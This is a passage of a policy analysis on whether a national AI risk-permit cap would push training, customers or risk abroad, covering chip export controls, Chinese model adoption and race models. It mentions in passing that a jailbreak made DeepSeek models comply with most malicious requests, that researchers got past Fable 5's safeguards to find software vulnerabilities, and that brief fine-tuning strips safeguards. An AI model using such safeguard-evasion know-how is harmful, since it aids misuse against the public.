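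Bitcoin mining is probably close to a worst case for leakage. A mining machine is about the size of a shoebox and works alone, so its owner can put a few hundred in a shipping container and plug them in wherever power is cheap. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips or more, with very fast connections between them and heavy cooling. The bitcoin network also shares out a fixed number of new coins, so when Chinese miners stopped, the remaining miners earned more and had a reason to expand. AI developers abroad would gain customers if a capped rival slowed down, but they might not make up the whole difference. China also banned mining completely, whereas a cap would let developers stay if they paid for permits.

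Export controls are another difference. Miners could ship their machines out of China freely, whereas an American developer would need the government's permission to ship its chips.

### How Chinese developers trained on American chips

A closer precedent has developed since October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. The controls covered shipments of chips, but Chinese companies could still use chips outside China over the internet. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, which owns TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He added that Malaysia had built around three gigawatts of data centre capacity in just a few years.

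One supplier, Singapore-based Megaspeed International, provides Chinese companies with computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026, Associated Press). A Republican congressman had already told the House in 2025 that existing controls did not cover remote access.

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had also brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China, about a third of the country's total, though the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some Chinese companies may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) discusses whether firms with operations in countries like Malaysia obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the required licences. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), the Commerce Department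 confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement covers subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, wherever those subsidiaries operate.

The remaining option was to rent computing power. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that American export law uses for chips. One H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Colossus 2 has nearly 2,000 times that much processing performance.

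The rule also closes some obvious loopholes. Data centres that share work as a single network count as one. A data centre that already serves Chinese customers above the threshold has 90 days to get a licence. Companies need licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the government thinks chips are likely to leak from those countries.

Chinese developers seem to have relied a good deal on overseas computing. Moonshot, a leading developer, usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This forecast assumes a complete cutoff, and the rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

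The Chinese companies went abroad to get chips, while developers under a risk permit cap would go abroad to avoid a cost, but the practical steps would be much the same. The Chinese companies' experience shows that a company can use computers in another country on a large scale without moving its researchers or headquarters. The United States took four years to respond even though it controlled the supply of chips, and a capping country without that control would find it harder to respond.

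American developers would also have an easier time abroad than Chinese ones. According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement for the five countries exempts qualifying users headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting. The Biden administration had wanted companies to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States, but that rule is gone. So current policy makes it hard for an American developer to leave the United States but fairly easy for it to train in Malaysia. A government that adopted a cap would have to deal with this kind of training abroad.

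### What developers threatened, and what they did

AI companies have warned several times that regulation would drive them or their staff away. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. Within days he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company later opened offices in Dublin and Paris, and in 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The threat was to stop serving European customers rather than to move training, and leaving would have lost OpenAI a large market.

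In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models. It warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so that warning was never tested. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, and OpenAI still had its headquarters in San Francisco when the law took effect in January 2026.

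OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House listed "regulatory arbitrage" among China's advantages, meaning that Chinese developers would benefit if individual American states passed their own AI laws. In this argument, American companies would lose ground without anyone relocating.

The law professor Gilad Abiri disputes that kind of reasoning in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Abiri argues that countries gain little by giving up safety rules for speed, because technological leads in AI disappear quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Abiri also argues that well-designed rules often help innovation, and that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty.

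The first argument can count for or against a cap. If foreign rivals are only months behind, a lead is hardly worth sacrificing safety for, but those rivals are also well placed to take over from a developer that a cap slows down. The second argument rests partly on research into environmental rules, which have generally had small effects on competitiveness. Like the European carbon evidence, that research mostly covers rules that were cheap to comply with.

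We can't conclude much from companies' past threats to leave, either. There are only a few cases, and companies have an obvious reason to exaggerate how readily they would leave. The laws that passed were mild and the toughest bill failed, so their staying is weak evidence of what they would do under a strict cap.

### Who would gain from a move

Regulatory arbitrage usually means that a company chooses to operate in the country whose rules suit it best. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes governments as also using their rules on AI, privacy and intellectual property to compete with one another, while companies try to shape those rules in their own favour. If every country sets its own rules, companies face a patchwork of requirements and can exploit the gaps between them. Harmonised rules would reduce both problems, but countries want different things and the stakes are high.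 Lancieri expects some pressure towards clubs of countries with similar interests, and also towards isolation.

A government that hosts a relocated training run can ask for a share of what the developer saves. Suppose training abroad would save a developer $600 million a year in permits but add $200 million in other costs. The developer and the host government could then divide the remaining $400 million. If only one country can supply enough electricity quickly, it can take much of this in taxes or demand that the developer pay for new power lines. If five countries can, they will bid against one another and the developer will keep most of it.

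Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments not to subsidise data centres. A government that can shorten the wait for approval has a lot of freedom in what it asks for in return. The Emirates could therefore profit from an American cap without offering developers money, while everyone would bear the extra risk.

### Making the duty follow the company

The simplest way to address offshore training is to write a law that applies wherever the training happens. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by how much computation it has used to train a model, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, regardless of where the computers were. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in 2025, applied to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates wholly or partly in the state. Under that version, a developer that trained a frontier model in Texas and sold it in New York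 would still be covered.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, gave OpenAI the same reply in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered any company that did business in California, so a company could not have avoided it by leaving the state.

A risk permit cap could work the same way. If it covered every developer with headquarters in the capping country and every developer that sold its models there, a company responsible for 500 units of risk would need 500 permits whether it trained in Ohio or Malaysia. To escape the cap, it would have to move its headquarters and give up its customers in the capping country. For an American company, the obstacles that Redwood Research describes would then also make the cap harder to escape. The headquarters test could be modeled on the chip rules, which already apply to subsidiaries according to the country where their ultimate parent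 is based.

The duty's sales and headquarters tests cover different companies. A rule based only on sales would miss a developer that kept a dangerous model for its own research and sold nothing. If the rule depended only on headquarters, foreign developers could sell into the country without being covered, and domestic ones would have a reason to reincorporate abroad.

Imposing the duty on a company is easier than checking what it does abroad. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require published safety plans and incident reports, which a company can write anywhere. A permit cap would require assessors to quantify risk, so they would need to inspect the data centre's security, and the host government might not let them in. The country with the cap could respond by assuming a high level of risk for any training run that its assessors cannot inspect. If that level were too low, as California's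 default emissions rate for imported electricity is, developers would gain by keeping assessors out.

Even a well-drafted duty would not reach a developer that is based abroad, trains abroad and sells only abroad. For now, few such developers outside China are near the frontier, and most of those few depend on American chips.

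## Would customers turn to models from outside the cap?

Some customers would switch to foreign models. Many companies already send routine work to cheap Chinese models, even without a cap. But most spending still goes to American developers, and companies that use Chinese models usually keep paying for American ones too.

A cap could drive customers to foreign models by delaying domestic ones or making them more expensive or more restricted. The alternatives would be mostly Chinese if the United States adopted the cap, and mostly Chinese or American if the European Union did.

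### How many companies use Chinese models

The best usage data come from three American companies, each covering a different part of the market. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. Vercel, a cloud company, runs a similar service. Both count tokens, the word fragments that AI companies use to measure and bill usage. Ramp tracks what American businesses spend, including on AI.

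The OpenRouter figures below come from CNBC, as quoted by Human Progress, and from eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*. The Vercel figures come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and the Ramp figure comes from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

| Measure | Period in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
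| Chinese models' share of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter | From February | 30–46%, later 60% |
| Four Chinese developers' share of tokens on Vercel | July | 36% |
| The same developers' share of spending on Vercel | July | 8.6% |
| US businesses with AI spending that use platforms offering open-weight models | August | 6.4% |

In the week to 22 November, six of the nine most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, and they processed 111 trillion tokens, compared with 19 trillion for the three American ones. These are the most dramatic usage figures but also the least representative, because people use OpenRouter to compare models and switch between them. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) points out that the data also leave out the developers' own services, the big cloud platforms and consumer apps.

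Ramp's figure is much lower partly because it counts businesses, so a company that spends millions counts the same as one that spends a few dollars. It is also only a proxy, because the platforms offer closed American models too and the figure excludes companies that download a model and run it themselves.

Companies that use these platforms rarely stop buying from American developers. In June, 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). Their median AI spending was $248 per employee, about 23 times that of a typical business that buys AI. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian thinks cheap models let these companies do more with AI instead of spending less on it. Businesses buying AI for the first time still choose American models.

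A few companies have switched completely. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive, Flo Crivello, said this saves millions. TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026) reports that Coinbase and Shopify have used Chinese models to cut costs. These two companies may not have dropped their American suppliers.

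There is less evidence about European companies. ERP Today's *Chinese AI Models Are Changing the Economics of AI in ERP* notes that no representative figures exist for them. Siemens has said it experimented with DeepSeek alongside American and European models, which falls well short of replacing them.

### How large the gaps are

The price gap depends heavily on which models one compares. In July, DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost a sixteenth of the average price per token on Vercel's service, but it is DeepSeek's cheapest model. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which competes for harder tasks, costs about a fifth as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Vercel found that open-weight models cost about a seventh as much per token as frontier ones, averaged over everything its customers used in July.

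Prices per token also overstate the saving, because some models use more tokens to do the same job. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, reports that GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000 tokens per task and GPT-5.5 uses 16,000. At a sixth of the price per token, GLM-5.2 would cost about 44% as much as GPT-5.5 per task.

The capability gap is small on some measures. On Arena, where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview by 2.7% in March 2026, according to a summary of the AI Index by Fudan University. Both countries have released stronger models since. Votes on ordinary questions are also a poor measure of performance on long, difficult tasks, where the best models tend to stand out. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, Kharazian judged in the summer that open models were only a few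 months behind.

Companies still pay a lot for that lead. On Vercel's service in July, Anthropic received 65% of spending for 30% of the tokens, even though a customer can switch models by changing one line of code. Jon Gordner, who runs a software start-up, told NPR that his company stays with American models because saving a few dollars isn't worthwhile if his team then spends two or three weeks fixing a cheaper model's mistakes (WNYC, *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*).

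Distrust of China limits adoption less than it otherwise would, because companies can use Chinese open-weight models without sending any data to China. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that many American users go through hosting companies that keep the data in the United States. In a 2025 survey by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, 71% of American respondents and 87% of those in the EU were willing to use Chinese models. More than half would do so only if the model ran outside China, according to Jiang's *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek*. Companies also face political risk, since the Trump administration has considered restricting Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*.

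### What a cap would change

Permit costs alone would probably not drive many customers away. The developer in the earlier example spends $600 million a year on permits. If it had $20 billion in sales, it could recover that cost by raising prices 3%, or 7.5% if it had to buy all its permits at auction for $1.5 billion. Customers who already pay five times as much as they would for GLM-5.2 are unlikely to leave over that. However, some customers are close to indifferent between the two models, and a tighter cap would make permits more expensive.

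Delays could matter much more. Suppose the best Chinese models are four months behind and a cap holds back every American release by six months. The Chinese models would then be the best available for two months. An American developer might respond by cutting the price of its older model, but customers with the hardest tasks would have a reason to switch that they don't have today.

Even then, many customers would not notice. Ramp found that Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June as its most capable generally available model, accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in July. A cap that delayed only the best models would leave most business use unaffected at first, though models as capable as today's best will be in ordinary use next year.

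Customers who want a cheaper model can also stay with an American developer. Most of the usage growth Ramp recorded in August came from cheaper American models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet. Under a risk permit cap, this switching would cause no leakage, and it might reduce risk at home if the cheaper model needed fewer permits. Developers with no cheap models would lose more customers to foreign rivals. Vercel notes that even Anthropic's least expensive model costs about two-thirds of the average price on Vercel's service, while OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano costs a sixth of the average.

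### When users lost access

Italy's temporary loss of ChatGPT in 2023 gives some idea of what users do when a model becomes unavailable. On 31 March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until 28 April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the coding output of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Italian users' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians made more use of tools for getting around internet blocks.

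The 50% figure may be fragile. Using data on more than 36,000 users, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Neither paper measured how many people turned to a competitor. ChatGPT had few good competitors in early 2023, so Italians had more reason to evade the block than they would today.

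Companies have also chosen to withhold products from the EU. Google released its chatbot Bard there in July 2023, about two months later than in most other countries. Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features on European iPhones until spring 2025, blaming the EU's Digital Markets Act. In September 2024, Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 barred people and companies based in the EU from using the versions that could interpret images, although they could still use products that other companies built on those versions.

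Switching was much harder in some of these cases than in others. An iPhone owner who wanted similar features would have had to buy another phone. A European software company that couldn't use Llama could download Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, an open-weight model that also interpreted images. There seem to be no public data on how many companies did so.

The most relevant case began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released two versions of its newest model, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either version. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time,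 so it cut off both versions for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Users got Fable 5 back the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department confirmed that exporting the models no longer required a licence, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners during the same period. Customers therefore couldn't simply move to the newest model from Anthropic's main American rival.

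No published data track where Fable 5's users went. The closest attempt, *Quantitative Analysis*, used OpenRouter's daily traffic. Anthropic's share of tokens fell from 20.7% in the week of the release to 17.6% two weeks later, while GLM's share rose from zero to 6.7%. The article concludes that GLM took most of what Anthropic lost.

That conclusion is too strong. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the ban, and a good, cheap model would have gained users anyway. GLM gained more than twice as much as Anthropic lost. The article's own daily figures also imply that an older version of GLM already had between 1% and 2% of the traffic, so GLM did not start from zero. Anthropic's share was 19.1% before Fable 5 came out, so it lost only 1.5 percentage points compared with an ordinary week.

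Other data show little lasting damage. The share of American businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, according to Ramp. In July, daily use of Fable 5 on Vercel's service returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new. Some of the original teams may have settled on another model, quite possibly Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Few companies could have come to rely on Fable 5 in four days, so a longer ban on an established model could have had a larger effect.

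The ban may have reduced foreign customers' trust more than their usage. In a commentary for the think tank CEPA, Marta Granados Hernández describes European politicians calling the ban a wake-up call and demanding European models. A permit cap with published rules would be less alarming than an order that took effect the same evening. But foreign companies might still want a second supplier if American regulators could delay the models they depend on.

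### Would demand go to less governed suppliers?

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that access restrictions can move risk instead of reducing it. Gomes expects that some people who lose access to a supervised service will use AI without their employer's knowledge, some will rely on foreign cloud companies, and some will turn to suppliers outside Western regulation. In all three cases, regulators would see less of how people use AI.

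The paper's evidence supports the first part of this argument better than the last. Gomes cites smugglers who moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips despite export controls. This shows people evading a hardware restriction, but it isn't evidence of which models customers choose. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Those employees may well have been using ChatGPT, which is subject to more regulation than many of its rivals. The paper's other main example is the growth of open-weight models and of tools for running them at home, which happened without any general restriction on closed models.

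Neither Italy's ChatGPT block nor the Fable 5 ban shows whether customers would switch to models from outside the cap. Italians found ways around the block, but probably to keep using ChatGPT. GLM gained users in June 2026, but at least partly because of its price and launch date. Demand for Chinese models had been growing quickly for months before the ban, mainly because they are cheap.

Gomes's framework also suggests that a permit cap would displace less demand than a ban. Gomes expects restrictions to keep more users under supervision when there is a governed alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services. A cap would leave supervised models on sale at a somewhat higher price. Gomes's warning would apply more directly if the cap were tight enough to keep the best models off the market.

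### When switching raises risk

Most switching adds very little risk by itself, because the foreign model already exists and most of its new users are harmless, such as a bank that moves its customer service chatbot to a Chinese model.

The exceptions are users whose activity needs monitoring. A developer that runs its own model can detect and block misuse, but it can't see what someone does with a downloaded copy. Gomes cites UK AI Security Institute findings that training on a few dozen examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. Anyone planning an attack can already download such a model, though, so a cap would add risk only through people it pushed away from supervised services. For example, a developer trying to save permits might block so much cybersecurity work that legitimate researchers moved to open-weight models, along with a few dangerous users.

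Foreign models can already do some of what governments want to restrict. The government banned Fable 5 after Amazon researchers got past its safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and reported that Kimi could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is right, an attacker could have switched to Kimi and done this task just as well, and the ban would have prevented little harm of this kind.

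The revenue from switching matters more, because a developer can spend what it earns from today's model on building a more dangerous one. Suppose a cap leads customers who spend $700 million a year on American models to move the same work to Chinese models at a seventh of the price. The Chinese developers would receive $100 million a year. If they already spend $3 billion a year on new models and add all of the new revenue, that budget would grow by about 3%. If their 300 units of risk grew in proportion, they would impose 10 more. With a cut of 400 units at home, the leakage rate would be 2.5%.

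If the Chinese models cost as much as the American ones, the developers would receive the full $700 million, their risk would rise by 70 units and the leakage rate would be 17.5%. Both figures are illustrations and rely on a guess that risk grows in line with spending. They ignore the cost of running the models, which would use up part of the revenue. But they show why counting tokens can greatly overstate leakage while foreign models are cheap.

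The developer may not even get the $100 million, because when an American hosting company runs a Chinese open-weight model, the customer pays the host and the developer may receive nothing. Chinese developers hope to earn money by selling cloud and support services around their free models, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. Those that earn more can't always spend the money on larger training runs, because American export controls limit the chips they can buy or rent.

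Users can help a developer without paying it. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US government commission, Luong (2026) describes a cycle in which wide adoption of Chinese models leads to improvements, which attract more users. Outside developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. Popularity may also help a company attract investors and staff. Nobody has estimated how much these effects speed up the next model, so the revenue calculation could be too low as well as too high.

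The revenue effect is likely to grow as Chinese models improve, because developers can charge more for better models. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models on Vercel's service. They accounted for nearly all of the rise in open-weight models' share of spending there, from under 4% in June to 8.6% in July. A cap that delayed American models would help the developers of these more expensive models, whose customers pay enough to make a difference to funding for the next training run.

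## Could a cap in one country raise total risk?

A cap could raise total risk if the activity it pushed abroad became several times more dangerous there, or if it led foreign developers to take much bigger risks with their existing work. Other effects would lower risk abroad. For example, Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and would probably advance more slowly if those models did. The evidence for most of these effects is theoretical, apart from some recent reporting on Chinese developers.

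### When leakage passes 100%

In the example used so far, the cap cuts risk at home by 400 units. Suppose 200 units of that cut come from better safeguards and 200 from activity that developers stop in the capping country. The safeguards push no activity abroad, but half of the stopped activity resumes in other countries.

If that activity is as safe abroad as it was at home, it adds 100 units and the leakage rate is 25%. Both figures rise quickly if it is more dangerous there.

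| Danger of the activity abroad, compared with home | Rise outside | Leakage rate | World total (1,300 before the cap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 100 | 25% | 1,000 |
| 3 times | 300 | 75% | 1,200 |
| 4 times | 400 | 100% | 1,300 |
| 6 times | 600 | 150% | 1,500 |

The general formula is:

Leakage rate = (a × u × r) + (x ÷ C)

Here C is the cut in risk at home, a is the share of the cut that comes from reduced activity, and u is the share of that activity that resumes abroad. The ratio of the activity's danger abroad to its danger at home is r, and x is any change the cap causes in the risk from work that foreign developers were already doing.

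If x is zero, total risk rises when r is greater than 1 ÷ (a × u), which is 4 in the example. This threshold would fall to 2 if the whole cut came from reduced activity. If the whole cut came from safeguards, no activity would move abroad and r wouldn't matter. A government therefore has a good reason to let developers save permits by improving their safeguards, and to assess those improvements quickly.

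The x term could also push leakage past 100%. Developers abroad impose 300 units before the cap. To cancel the benefit of the cap, their existing work would have to become twice as dangerous if r is 1, or a third more dangerous if r is 3.

A capping country could estimate C and a reasonably well, because its assessors would see what each developer had changed. It could roughly estimate u from sales and data centre records, though it would have to guess what would have happened without the cap. The terms r and x depend on risks inside foreign companies that have no duty to admit assessors. The formula also treats risk as proportional to activity, which is only roughly true for AI.

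In the north-eastern American carbon market, where gas replaced coal, r was below one half.

### Is AI development more dangerous abroad?

The answer depends on who takes up the activity. An American developer that rents a data centre in Malaysia keeps the same staff and methods, so r should be close to 1, or somewhat higher if the site is easier to break into.

Chinese developers appear to have weaker safeguards than American ones. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of several DeepSeek models. Under a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The US government regards China as a rival, and DeepSeek has released newer models since the tests.

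Using the ratio of 94 to 8, about 12, as r would be a mistake. With the other numbers in the example, it would imply a leakage rate of 300%. The test measured resistance to one kind of misuse, so it is weak evidence about whether a developer could lose control of a model or have it stolen. A less capable model can also be less dangerous even if it refuses less often. Still, the result makes it hard to rule out an r above 4 for misuse.

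Differences between companies may matter as much as differences between countries. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, grades developers on their safety practices. In December 2025 its best grade was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI. The Chinese developers all got some form of D, but so did Meta and xAI. The grades rely heavily on what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive developer would score badly. Estimating r requires a comparison of catastrophe probabilities, and nobody has published one.

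### What foreign developers learn from the leader

The best evidence on x concerns distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. If Chinese developers rely on distillation, a cap that delayed American models would also delay theirs.

American companies and officials say the practice is widespread. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of extracting Claude's capabilities, and that OpenAI made similar allegations in a letter to lawmakers. China's foreign ministry called the American claims groundless. The accusers have commercial and political reasons to exaggerate, but *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (Reuters, 2026) supports the general point, drawing on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents,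 company disclosures and other documents that describe increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output.

Z.ai missed the planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had made distillation harder, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times. The source added that new limits on overseas computing could push the launch into 2027. Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says a new design lets it match models about three times its size.

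Many Chinese companies have turned to distilling Google's latest models since OpenAI and Anthropic cracked down on the practice, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. A cap would therefore slow followers much less if it delayed only some of the leading developers.

Distillation helps a developer catch up but is much less useful for getting ahead. Its effect on leakage therefore depends on how far behind the followers are, and estimates of that lag vary. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months for open-weight models in late 2025, and at seven months for Chinese models since 2023. Since most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, the difference shows how much the estimate depends on the method. In April 2026 O'Brien quoted a Stanford University report that the performance gap between the US and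 China had "effectively closed". By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, was forecasting a gap of up to nine months because of chip controls and the crackdown on distillation.

If slower American releases made the risk from existing foreign development 10% lower than it would otherwise be, x would be −30 units, and the leakage rate in the example would fall from 25% to 17.5%.

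The capping country could lose some of this benefit by making its models harder to copy. If American developers had already stopped most distillation before the cap, delaying their models would slow foreign rivals less. A cap is therefore most likely to slow foreign developers if copying is still easy.

Safeguards invented because of the cap could also spread abroad, as cleaner technology does under a carbon price. But a high permit price would make a good safeguard commercially valuable, so its inventor might keep it secret. A government could discourage secrecy by giving developers credit for publishing their methods.

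Better safety methods can reduce risk by less than expected. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe on international technology races, presents a model in which making a technology safer can encourage states to use more dangerous versions of it. This can cancel some or all of the benefit.

Other governments might also copy the cap itself. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. But New York and California are in the same country, and both laws are cheap to comply with, so the example is little evidence of whether China would copy an expensive American permit system.

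### Cheaper chips

If a cap made AI chips cheaper, as carbon caps do with fuel, the number of chips that went abroad would depend on how chipmakers responded to the lower prices.

Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of recent AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and 28% to other countries. Suppose an American cap leads American developers to buy fewer chips, and that for each 1% fall in price, foreign buyers take 1% more and chipmakers produce 1% less. Foreign buyers would then pick up 28 ÷ (28 + 100), or about 22%, of the chips that American developers gave up. If chipmakers kept production the same, which is more realistic over a few months, foreign buyers would buy all of them.

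The American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres gives a partial example of this effect in the opposite direction, because Chinese customers had to cut back. *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The chief executive of Liquid Compute, whose price index supplied those figures, said that Asian data centres were "trying to broker it into the US" (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*).

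The rule may not have caused the fall in price. It had been in force for less than a week, and The Information was reporting unsold servers and falling rental rates more generally.

Chips should still matter less for leakage than coal does. Burning coal always releases carbon dioxide, but a developer can use the same chips for safer work, so a risk permit cap needn't reduce chip purchases much. Permits for computing power, like those Christoph proposed, would affect the chip market more. Export controls would also keep many of the cheaper chips away from Chinese developers, so developers in countries on better terms with the United States would probably benefit first.

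### Would a closer race be more dangerous?

A cap would probably narrow the lead of the country that adopted it, and many people fear that developers in a close race would neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how this could happen.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to the winner's safety level, and if it doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

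A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus a number called enmity if a rival succeeds. A rival's success is as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1, and the team doesn't care who wins when enmity is 0.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the second team can win by setting its safety level just below s − 0.3. Its expected payoff is then about s − 0.3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − enmity) × s. The second team therefore does better by lowering its safety level to win if enmity × s is more than 0.3.

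To stay in front, the leader must keep its safety level at or below its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If its lead shrinks to 0.2, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. But at an enmity of 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety with either lead. These probabilities are not forecasts, but they illustrate why a lead matters more between bitter rivals.

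This model has no cap. Adding one changes the result because the leader is no longer free to cut its precautions. The table applies the cap only to the leader and keeps the lead at 0.3 and the enmity at 1.

| Minimum safety for the leader | Who wins | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | Second team | Just under 0.2 | About 80% |
| 0.8 | Second team | Just under 0.5 | About 50% |

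The weaker cap raises total risk because it slows the leader just enough for a less careful team to overtake it. The stricter cap lowers total risk because the second team can beat such a cautious leader without cutting many corners. A minimum of 0.6 leaves total risk unchanged. A government might reasonably dislike both outcomes, since its own developer loses the race either way.

The model assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption for a race between two states. In their version, a better score only improves a state's chances:

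Chance that state 1 wins = e^(m × score 1) ÷ (e^(m × score 1) + e^(m × score 2))

Here e is about 2.718, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% if m is 10. When m is low, cutting corners gains a state very little, so both states are more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low early in research, when luck matters a lot, and higher once everyone knows what to build.

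Whether a closer race is safer depends partly on what the two states know. If each knows only its own capability, a weak state takes the biggest risks because it expects to be behind, and a follower that catches up can be more cautious. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the late 1950s, when the United States wrongly believed it was far behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles and rushed to build more. By 1961 it had 40, compared with the Soviet Union's 4.

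In the model, if capabilities are public, a large lead discourages the follower from competing, and a small lead is more dangerous. One example is the space race, which the United States joined in earnest after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. This example illustrates the model but doesn't test it.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* adds that a closer race is also safer when the rivals are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable. Such a follower will gamble on a risky technology while it is behind and become more careful if it catches up. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower waits until it has caught up before taking such risks, so a closer race is more dangerous.

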